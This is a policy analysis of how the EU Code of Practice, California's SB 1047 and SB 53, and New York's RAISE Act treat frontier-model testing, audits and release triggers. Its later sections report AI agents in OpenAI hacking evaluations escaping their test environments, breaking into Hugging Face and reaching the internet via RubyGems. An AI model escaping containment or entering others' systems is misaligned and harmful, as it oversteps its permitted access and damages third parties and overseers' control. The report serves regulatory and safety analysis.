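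Even the developers that described their elicitation used different scoring. OpenAI reported some hacking tests as "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic used the best of five attempts in a virology test. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it would pass that task about 83% of the time with five attempts and about 99% with twelve. An official who saw only the scores could conclude that one model was more capable when only the scoring differed.

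These comparisons measure what developers disclosed, not how good their tests were. "Not mentioned" may mean that a developer did no elicitation or did not publish it. The survey answers are self-reported. Llama 4 and R1 came out before the final Code, which Meta declined to sign. All eight models are now old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, before the release of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

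The next full edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies, and their risk assessment grades covered elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while the other four failed. The reviewers chose their own weights and did not grade compliance with the Code. They found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta to make theirs measurable. Measure 4.1 of the Code already requires this of signatories.

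In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models against the Code's four named risks. They sorted 19 public benchmarks under those risks and drew 1,188 test items from them. They reworded each item in four ways, placed it in a simulated workplace scenario and scored how safely the models responded. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the average when they counted only each model's worst response to each item.

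Some of that fall would occur even if every version of an item were equally difficult. A model that failed at random and responded safely 90% of the time to each version would average 90%, but it would respond safely to all five versions only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. The worst case still matters for misuse, since an attacker can rephrase a request until one version works. The rewording also introduced some error. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm, and the rate was lowest for manipulation.

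Emmerson and colleagues cite an earlier study, Bench-2-CoP, that found substantial gaps when it matched existing benchmark questions to the Code. They acknowledge that experts may reasonably disagree about which benchmarks give the best evidence for each risk. Their dashboard shows how much a result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not whether a developer's own evaluation met Appendix 3.

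### Should the criteria include numbers?

The Code's drafters had considered key performance indicators, measurable targets that would show whether a signatory was keeping its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped them and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. According to the draft, readers should not expect any in the final version. For each safety and security measure proposed in that draft, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies.

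The numbers in the final chapter mostly concern time and paperwork, such as the 20 business days and the five samples. The chapter sets no minimum number of attempts, acceptable error margin or computing budget. CSET called it a "minimum standard of practice", but it is hard to enforce a minimum without quantities. One developer could test an ability with 5 attempts and another could test the same ability with 500, and both could claim internal validity.

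A single sample size would not suit every method, though. Thirty attempts at a simulated network give a rough success rate, but 30 questions make a very small benchmark, and an uplift study with 30 volunteers would detect only a large effect. Red-teaming may not produce a success rate. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives separate advice for uplift studies and benchmarks, as well as suggestions that may apply to many kinds of test.

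This is a good argument against one number for all tests and a weaker one against numbers for each method, but it does not apply to a rule about uncertainty. The Code could require developers to report an interval with every success rate, and to treat a risk tier as reached unless the whole interval lies below it. With a tier at 50%, the earlier Mythos checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 would count as reaching the tier, because the interval extends to 65%. Nine successes in 30 attempts is the same rate, but the interval would extend only to about 49%, just below the tier. Developers would have a reason to run more attempts, and the rule would put a figure on part of the safety margin that Measure 4.1 already requires.

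Extra attempts cannot make up for weak tools, so the AI Office could also describe the attacker whom testers must match. It could specify a team size, an amount of time and a budget, as the glossary does for thieves.

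## How did the testing language change from California's SB 1047 to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act?

American legislators also first tried to require good testing. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test with reasonable care and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar bar on release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, and New York replaced the text of its bill about three months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. The current laws in both states instead require a developer to publish its own plan and follow it.

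### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions. It focused on "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

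Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and roughly means the care a sensible person would take in the same position.

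The bill did not define careful testing, but it listed four considerations for judging a developer's care:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the "quality and rigor" of the developer's work in investigating and evaluating the risks.

SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive". A court could therefore have found the whole industry's testing careless, as Judge Learned Hand did in The T.J. Hooper (1932) with tug owners who had not equipped their boats with radios.

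The protocol also had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The bill defined these to include fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. Most of these are elicitation techniques, so the bill covered elicitation without using the word. A developer that tested only the public version of its model, with its refusals intact, would have had little to write in this part of the protocol.

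SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". For a simulated network attack, that would mean recording the model version, prompts, tools, computing limit, number of attempts and scoring rule. Reporting only that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would not be enough.

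The replication clause applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not ensure that the tests were good, since a bad test can also be replicated. It required developers to keep the records but not to publish them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the public would get to examine and replicate the safety test results, but the final bill gave the public only redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report.

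Two further clauses in SB 1047 gave the testing duty consequences. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The final text also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis had proposed starting audits in 2028. The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, including the duties of reasonable care, and so would have had to judge whether the testing was good enough.

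### The objections and the veto

CalMatters (2024), a Californian news organisation, reported that opponents argued the cost of compliance would hurt the industry, especially startups, and that fear of legal liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source AI tools. The open-source objection follows from the bill's wording, which required developers to consider the risk from copies that other people had modified, up to a limit on the computing they used. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot control those changes or take the model back.

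Supporters of SB 1047 included Anthropic, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, CalMatters reported. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said its purpose was to write into law the safety testing that companies had already agreed to do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defended the wording, arguing that developers would design the details of their own protocols and that the bill mainly clarified an existing duty, because tort law already required them to take reasonable care.

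That defence is largely right about the testing clauses, which named no benchmark, sample size or pass mark. Anthropic's 2025 complaint about the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" better fits other parts of the bill, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The testing clauses were demanding but let a developer choose its own method, though it could not be sure in advance that a court would accept that method.

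The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate gave its final approval by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy (2024), a site that tracks legislation. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, reproduces most of his reasons:

- Covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.
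- The bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- Regulation needed a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and had to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. In the passages the committee quotes, he does not object to reasonable care, repeatable tests or audits.

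His first reason supports a wider law, not a weaker testing duty. The second is less persuasive for general-purpose models, because the model a shop uses to answer customers' questions may also be the one somebody else asks for help with a weapon. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but the bill's test records and audits would have produced some of it.

### What the Working Group recommended

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

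The group emphasised transparency most, an approach Anthropic summarised as "trust but verify". AI companies know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, and the group compared them with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It wanted developers to explain the risks of their models, the measures they take against those risks, and how the two relate.

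The table compares the group's main recommendations, as the committee's analysis describes them, with the law that followed.

| Working Group's recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Focus on the risk a model adds to that from existing technology, such as search engines | Adopted: the law excludes risks from information available elsewhere in substantially similar form |
| Publish information about risks and mitigations | Adopted, through the framework and the transparency report |
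| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Adopted, with reports open to any member of the public |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers as well as broken laws | Partly adopted: covers employees who work on these risks, but not contractors |
| Keep a way to update the thresholds, and to replace the measures they use | Weakened: a state department can only recommend changes |
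| Have independent parties evaluate safety practices | Mostly dropped: developers only describe their use of third parties |
| Avoid thresholds based on a company's general size | Not followed: the heavier duties depend on revenue |

Business groups objected to the last row. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that small companies can build powerful and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, ties its heavier duties to revenue, so its framework and risk-assessment rules can miss the kind of developer he had warned about.

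### How SB 53 lost its testing clause

Wiener's SB 53 initially kept some of SB 1047's testing language. An earlier version required a large developer to publish a protocol that described "in specific detail" the testing procedures it used to assess catastrophic risks, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). From 2030 an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. This audit was already weaker than the one in SB 1047, because the auditor would not have needed to judge whether the protocol was good enough.

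In September 2025 legislators amended the bill to remove both provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the amendments as a response to the opposition's concerns, and the trade associations thanked the bill's author for requiring less detail in the framework. The section on the framework and the transparency report now uses "assess" and "assessments", and never "test" or "testing".

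The duties also no longer include "reasonable care," though the legislature's findings at the start of the act state that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings can help a court interpret a law, but the attorney general cannot sue a company for breaching them.

The narrower SB 53 was much easier to pass. An earlier version passed the Senate 37–0, and Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

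### What SB 53 requires a developer to describe

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI policy documents. Five of these subjects directly concern testing.

The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The thresholds "may" have several tiers. They don't have to be measurable, as they do under the EU Code. For example, a developer could use the threshold "the model gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon" without explaining what it counts as significant.

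The developer must describe how it applies safeguards "based on the results" of its assessments. This links the tests to a response but lets the developer choose it.

The developer must describe how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company.

The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards. There is no minimum amount of third-party work and, unlike in the EU Code, no definition of independence.

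SB 1047 would have required developers to "consider" best practice and guidance from bodies such as NIST. SB 53 requires them to describe publicly how their framework incorporates standards and best practices, which outsiders can check more easily than whether a developer considered them. But the law refers to "industry-consensus" best practices, meaning those the companies already agree on, and these would rarely include a new and better test.

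It is unclear whether a developer could comply by writing that it does not assess a risk at all. The committee's analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that an honest "we do not" might be enough. But the statute refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, which implies that some exist. Its wording on third parties is weaker, and a company could probably write that it relies on its own staff and explain why. Until a court decides, the safest reading for a developer is that it needs some threshold and some way of assessing models against it, however crude.

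When it releases a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Third-party evaluators don't have to take part, as long as the developer discloses in the report that they didn't. The developer can put all this in the system card it already publishes with a new model.

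The law does not define a summary. Suppose a company writes, "We assessed the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It remained below our thresholds in both areas." This is arguably a summary, because it names the assessments and gives the results, but a reader could not tell whether the company ran a quiz or a six-month study. The ban on materially misleading statements limits what the company can leave out, but it is a poor substitute for a list of required contents. The law also says developers are encouraged, "but not required," to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

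Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must say what kind of material they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but they have no general duty to keep test records that someone else could use to repeat the tests.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and its text was closer to SB 1047. New York gives each amended version of a bill, called a "print", its own letter, and the legislature passed print B. Print A, as published by the New York State Senate, required a safety and security protocol that described "in detail" the procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

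Print A was more specific than SB 1047 about what the tests should cover. The protocol had to describe how developers assessed whether someone could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software, use it to create another frontier model or run it with "increased computational resources", and whether the model could evade control. The computing clause is particularly useful because a test with a small budget can understate what a well-funded attacker could do, as the UK's simulated network attacks showed.

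Print A of the RAISE Act copied SB 1047's requirement to record tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, but dropped the separate duty to assess each model before release. The duty to test came instead from the requirement to implement the safety and security protocol, and developers had to record the tests used in "any assessment".

According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the passed bill also required large developers to implement a protocol and safeguards and review the protocol every year, and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

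Print A required an annual audit, but accounts of the passed bill differ. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the bill's duties, while Willkie's summary does not mention them.

Before signing the bill, Hochul agreed with legislators to change it. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that took much of the Californian text and kept a few of New York's provisions. The legislature completed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it later that month.

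The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the RAISE Act by replacing its original article. It removed the safety protocol, the duty to describe a testing procedure and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The new article instead requires a framework covering the same ten subjects as SB 53, and the same transparency report. According to MultiState, the final act also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

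California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A general statement of intent might satisfy California's wording but would be a weak answer to New York's, which is about practice. Since a company would probably rather write one framework than two, New York's wording may set the level of detail for both states. It still leaves the choice of test to the developer, so a detailed description of a poor test would comply.

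The amended act also differs from California's in its administration. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office that runs the law can make rules, and large developers pay its costs. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which gives ownership details and contacts. So New York still has a direct bar on releasing models, but the bar now depends on a filing and a fee rather than on how dangerous the model is.

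Hochul complained that the original bill lacked specificity, which was a fair criticism of phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" that the bill left regulators and courts to interpret. But the replacement is no more specific about what good testing involves. It gives developers more certainty mainly because compliance no longer depends on how good their testing was.

### The four texts side by side

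The table compares the testing clauses. For the 2025 RAISE bill, "print A" marks wording from the version before the one that passed.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE bill (signed December 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must test | Yes: assess each model before release, with a procedure that takes reasonable care | No separate duty: carry out the assessments in its own framework | Through the protocol, which must include a testing procedure (print A) | As SB 53 |
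| Must describe | The testing procedure, with detail on later modifications of the model | How it "approaches" thresholds, assessments, mitigations and third parties; summaries of results at release | The testing procedure "in detail", including misuse and extra computing power (print A) | "In detail" how it "handles" the same subjects as SB 53; summaries of results at release |
| Must be repeatable | Yes: records that let third parties replicate the procedure | No | Yes, in the same words (print A) | No |
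| Must not release | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only if its own framework forbids release | If release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only if its own framework forbids release, or it has not filed its disclosure statement |
| Must be audited | Yes, every year from 2026 | No: dropped from an earlier version | Every year in print A; accounts of the passed text differ | No |

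### From testing well to following a plan

To see the effect of these changes, suppose a developer gives its model 100 multiple-choice questions to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, while its main competitors run human uplift studies in a laboratory.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a developer's protocol was worse than its peers', that its evaluation lacked rigour and that it had not taken reasonable care. The developer could have answered that uplift studies are expensive and noisy, and a judge would have had to decide. Under SB 53, the attorney general would check whether the developer followed its own framework. A company that promised a quiz, ran it and reported the result honestly has complied. A competitor that promised a laboratory study but ran only the quiz has broken the law, although both companies did the same testing.

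The law therefore puts companies that promise more at greater legal risk. The only pressures to promise more are public criticism, competitors' practices and New York's demand for detail.

Supporters have a serious argument for the change. A state lawyer can check whether a developer followed its published plan, and the developer knows in advance what it has to do. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would hold all covered companies to practices that several already followed. Anthropic did not claim that the law would improve the best companies' testing, only that it would stop the others from falling too far behind. This argument is most convincing for developers that had published little.

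Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. If one company commits to a laboratory study and another to a quiz, journalists, customers and legislators can ask why. California's legislature was counting on this when it found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. But SB 53 sets no standard format, list of tests or scoring rule, so the reports need not be comparable. According to the committee's analysis, model cards differ so much in detail that some models can look safer than others when they are not. The law still allows a model card to serve as the transparency report.

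Critics of SB 53 thought it gave up too much. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, wrote that it required companies to disclose their safety practices "while stopping short of mandating actual safety testing". This describes the text accurately but is a little harsh about its effect, since a developer that promises tests in its framework must then run them. The lack of required audits is harder to defend. The public sees only summaries, the state does not routinely receive test records, and the whistleblower protections do not cover outside red-teamers, who may be the first to notice a badly run test. Illinois has since included compliance audits in its own law.

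Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, defended the passed bill by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags (New York State Senate, 2025). The comparison fits the passed bill, which banned some releases. The amended law is closer to requiring each car maker to publish its seatbelt policy and follow it.

The trade associations, on the other side, thought a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes and worried that reports to the state could help criminals or foreign adversaries if they leaked. Their complaint about paperwork has some force, because a law made up largely of documents and deadlines will tend to punish faults in documents. That tendency is a consequence of removing the duties on testing itself.

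Nobody can show that SB 1047 would have produced better tests. Its reasonable-care clause might have failed because the attorney general lacked the experts to challenge a developer, or because companies copied one another's protocols so that none looked inferior. These doubts do not apply to the replication clause, since a company can keep a repeatable record of its tests without anyone defining good testing and without publishing secrets. If the states had kept that clause, an investigator, or an auditor under a later law, could at least have repeated a developer's tests and then tried harder ones.

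## When must a model be tested, and do the laws cover tests run before release?

An AI company trains a large model for months, saving versions along the way, then uses it internally, releases it and keeps changing it. A testing requirement has to apply at some point in that sequence. If a law requires testing only at release, the developer can test the finished product thoroughly, but has no duty to test the model while only its own staff are using it, or again after customers have connected it to new tools.

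### What sets off a test

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to test a model throughout its life. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training computation or the first time the model can browse the web. Depending on the results, the signatory must test more widely or start the full assessment early. In any case, it must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

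California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie their main disclosures to deployment, which means making the model available to third parties. A large developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Any earlier testing depends on what the developer has promised in its own framework. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that Illinois's new law also names development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still start at deployment.

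Neither approach gives officials much time to study the results before release. A developer in California can publish on launch day. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its report by the day it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version.

| Moment | EU Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Lighter tests at trigger points the developer chooses | Only what the developer's framework promises |
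| Release | Full assessment beforehand; report to the AI Office by release day | Published summaries of assessments by release day |
| After a change | New assessment if abilities, tools or computing power change materially | New report for a "substantially modified" version |
| Internal use | Allowed only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Framework must cover the risks; regular summaries go to the state |

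### Abilities that appear after the test

A model can become more capable without any change to its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Customers may connect it to a browser or a hacking tool. Someone may write better scaffolding, the surrounding software that splits a task into steps, stores notes and retries after errors. Users may pay for more attempts, which makes at least one success more likely. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can also remove the refusals that made the model look safe.

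The Code partly addresses this by requiring the safety margin in Measure 4.1 to allow for improvements after the assessment. Measure 7.6 then lists further training, new tools and more computing power during use as reasons to update the report. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version. If the change comes from outside, such as when somebody publishes a better agent program, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" after it finds out to finish the assessment.

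Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. A fixed deadline is a cruder trigger than a material change, but it is easier to enforce because a signatory that skips an update has to show that an exception applies, such as that the model's abilities have not changed. Without the deadline, the AI Office would have to show that something material had changed.

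The state laws do not define "substantially modified". The developer's framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could decide that every new round of training requires a report, and another that only a model with a new name does, and both would comply. Giving an existing model a browser might not be a substantial modification, and it uses none of the training computation that the laws count.

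Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the 10²⁵-operation threshold, that is more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to train a model to stop refusing requests. In most cases, then, only the original developer has a duty to test.

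### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 is clearer than EU law about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from using its models within the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send, but it might be breaking its own framework.

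The Code's wording is stricter. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. But the AI Office receives a Model Report only when a model goes on the market, so a company could use a model internally for years without filing one. The Code is also a way of showing compliance with the AI Act, so Measure 4.2 has little legal force over an unreleased model if the Act does not cover such models.

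### The break-in at Hugging Face

That doubt became a practical problem in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

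The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

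The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties under the EU AI Act run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official thinks the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

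The exception for real-world testing does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data, and nobody planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face. Recital 97 is more useful. It excludes a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act may cover an in-house model that fails either condition. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

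On the wording alone, Scannell's reading is still stronger for a model that never goes on sale, because a recital cannot override an exemption in the Act's articles. The Commission's position is easier to defend for a model that later reaches the market, since the provider then has to show how it managed the risks during development. If any of the other models involved was already on sale, the exemption may not protect OpenAI for that model.

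The official's reading also has a practical weakness, because it makes the Act's reach depend on where the agents go. A developer that isolated its agents poorly would be outside the Act if they broke into a company with no European customers. It would also have no duty to contain the agents beforehand. By contrast, EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms requires a laboratory to assess the risk and apply a matching level of containment before work begins.

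The break-in also came a few weeks before the AI Office could enforce the rules, and the office's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model suit products on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company fixes the problem.

### Questions and incident reports

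The AI Office sent general information requests to more than 30 providers in August, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this in October. According to Bot Mutiny, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use as the topics of these requests. The August letters covered much the same topics, so some of these may be the same requests.

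By late November the Commission was asking more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission had found no breach when Hardwareluxx reported on the October requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report, though Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026) disagrees in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. He considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

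OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier escape in May 2026, when models under test used RubyGems, a site for sharing program packages, to reach the internet. The company said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's. The site's operators had to freeze new registrations temporarily. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which also leaves room for argument about what counts as serious.

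### California and the kill switch bill

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The break-in did not cause the kinds of harm that the law makes reportable. The law also covers deceiving a developer, but exploiting a software flaw does not clearly count as that.

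If SB 53 otherwise covered what happened in OpenAI's evaluation, the law's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not have applied, because OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported anything to the state, since SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests.

A large developer must also follow its own framework, whether or not it has released the model. If the developer promises in its framework to isolate dangerous tests, an escape could be a violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was investigating the break-in, according to 24 Chasa. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law and that the company calls the suit completely without merit.

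Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report certain incidents within 15 days. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

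Supporters could argue that the agents had left the test once they were on Hugging Face's servers. The condition about third parties is harder to overcome when the model is unreleased. In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

The exclusion for testing is sensible because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and without it a developer might have to report every successful red-teaming session. A drafter could keep the exclusion but count an event as structured testing only while every system it affects belongs to the developer or to someone who agreed to the test.

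### Must the test itself be safe?

Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws expressly require a developer to contain a general-purpose model during a test. The closest provisions concern protecting the model itself. Commitment 6 of the Code requires cybersecurity throughout the model's life, with the stated aim of preventing unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. SB 53 makes developers describe how they secure the parameters of unreleased models. Measures that stop a model from copying itself out of a laboratory might also stop it from attacking someone else's server, but a developer could secure the parameters and still let an agent reach the internet. Even the vetoed SB 1047 exempted training and evaluation from its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

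OpenAI has since proposed amending SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security during development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. These changes would fill much of the gap, but the monitoring duty might not cover the RubyGems incident, in which, on OpenAI's account, the agents collected only public information. It also might not cover an attack that destroyed data without revealing any.

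A broader clause could read as follows, with invented time limits:

> (1) Before a test in which a frontier model may attack computer systems, the developer shall isolate the test from the internet and from every system whose owner has not agreed in writing to take part. Someone who did not build the isolation shall first try to break it. (2) The developer shall monitor each run as it happens and be able to stop all runs within 15 minutes. (3) The developer shall report to the regulator within five days any access that a model gains to a system outside the test, whether or not harm follows. (4) This section applies whether or not the developer has released the model or intends to.

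The second paragraph is necessary because the agents at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw, which the check in the first paragraph might have missed. The third paragraph would have covered the RubyGems case without an argument about how serious it was. EU legislators would also have to amend the exemption for research and testing, because the fourth paragraph would otherwise conflict with it.

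Isolation makes a test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. The written agreement partly solves this, because a company could agree to let the model attack its network under supervision. More seriously, these burdens fall only on developers that run dangerous tests, so the clause would discourage such tests unless the law also required them. A state could reduce that effect by lowering penalties for developers that report an escape promptly. The Code's recitals already state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

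## What happens when a US legislature leaves test design to an agency?

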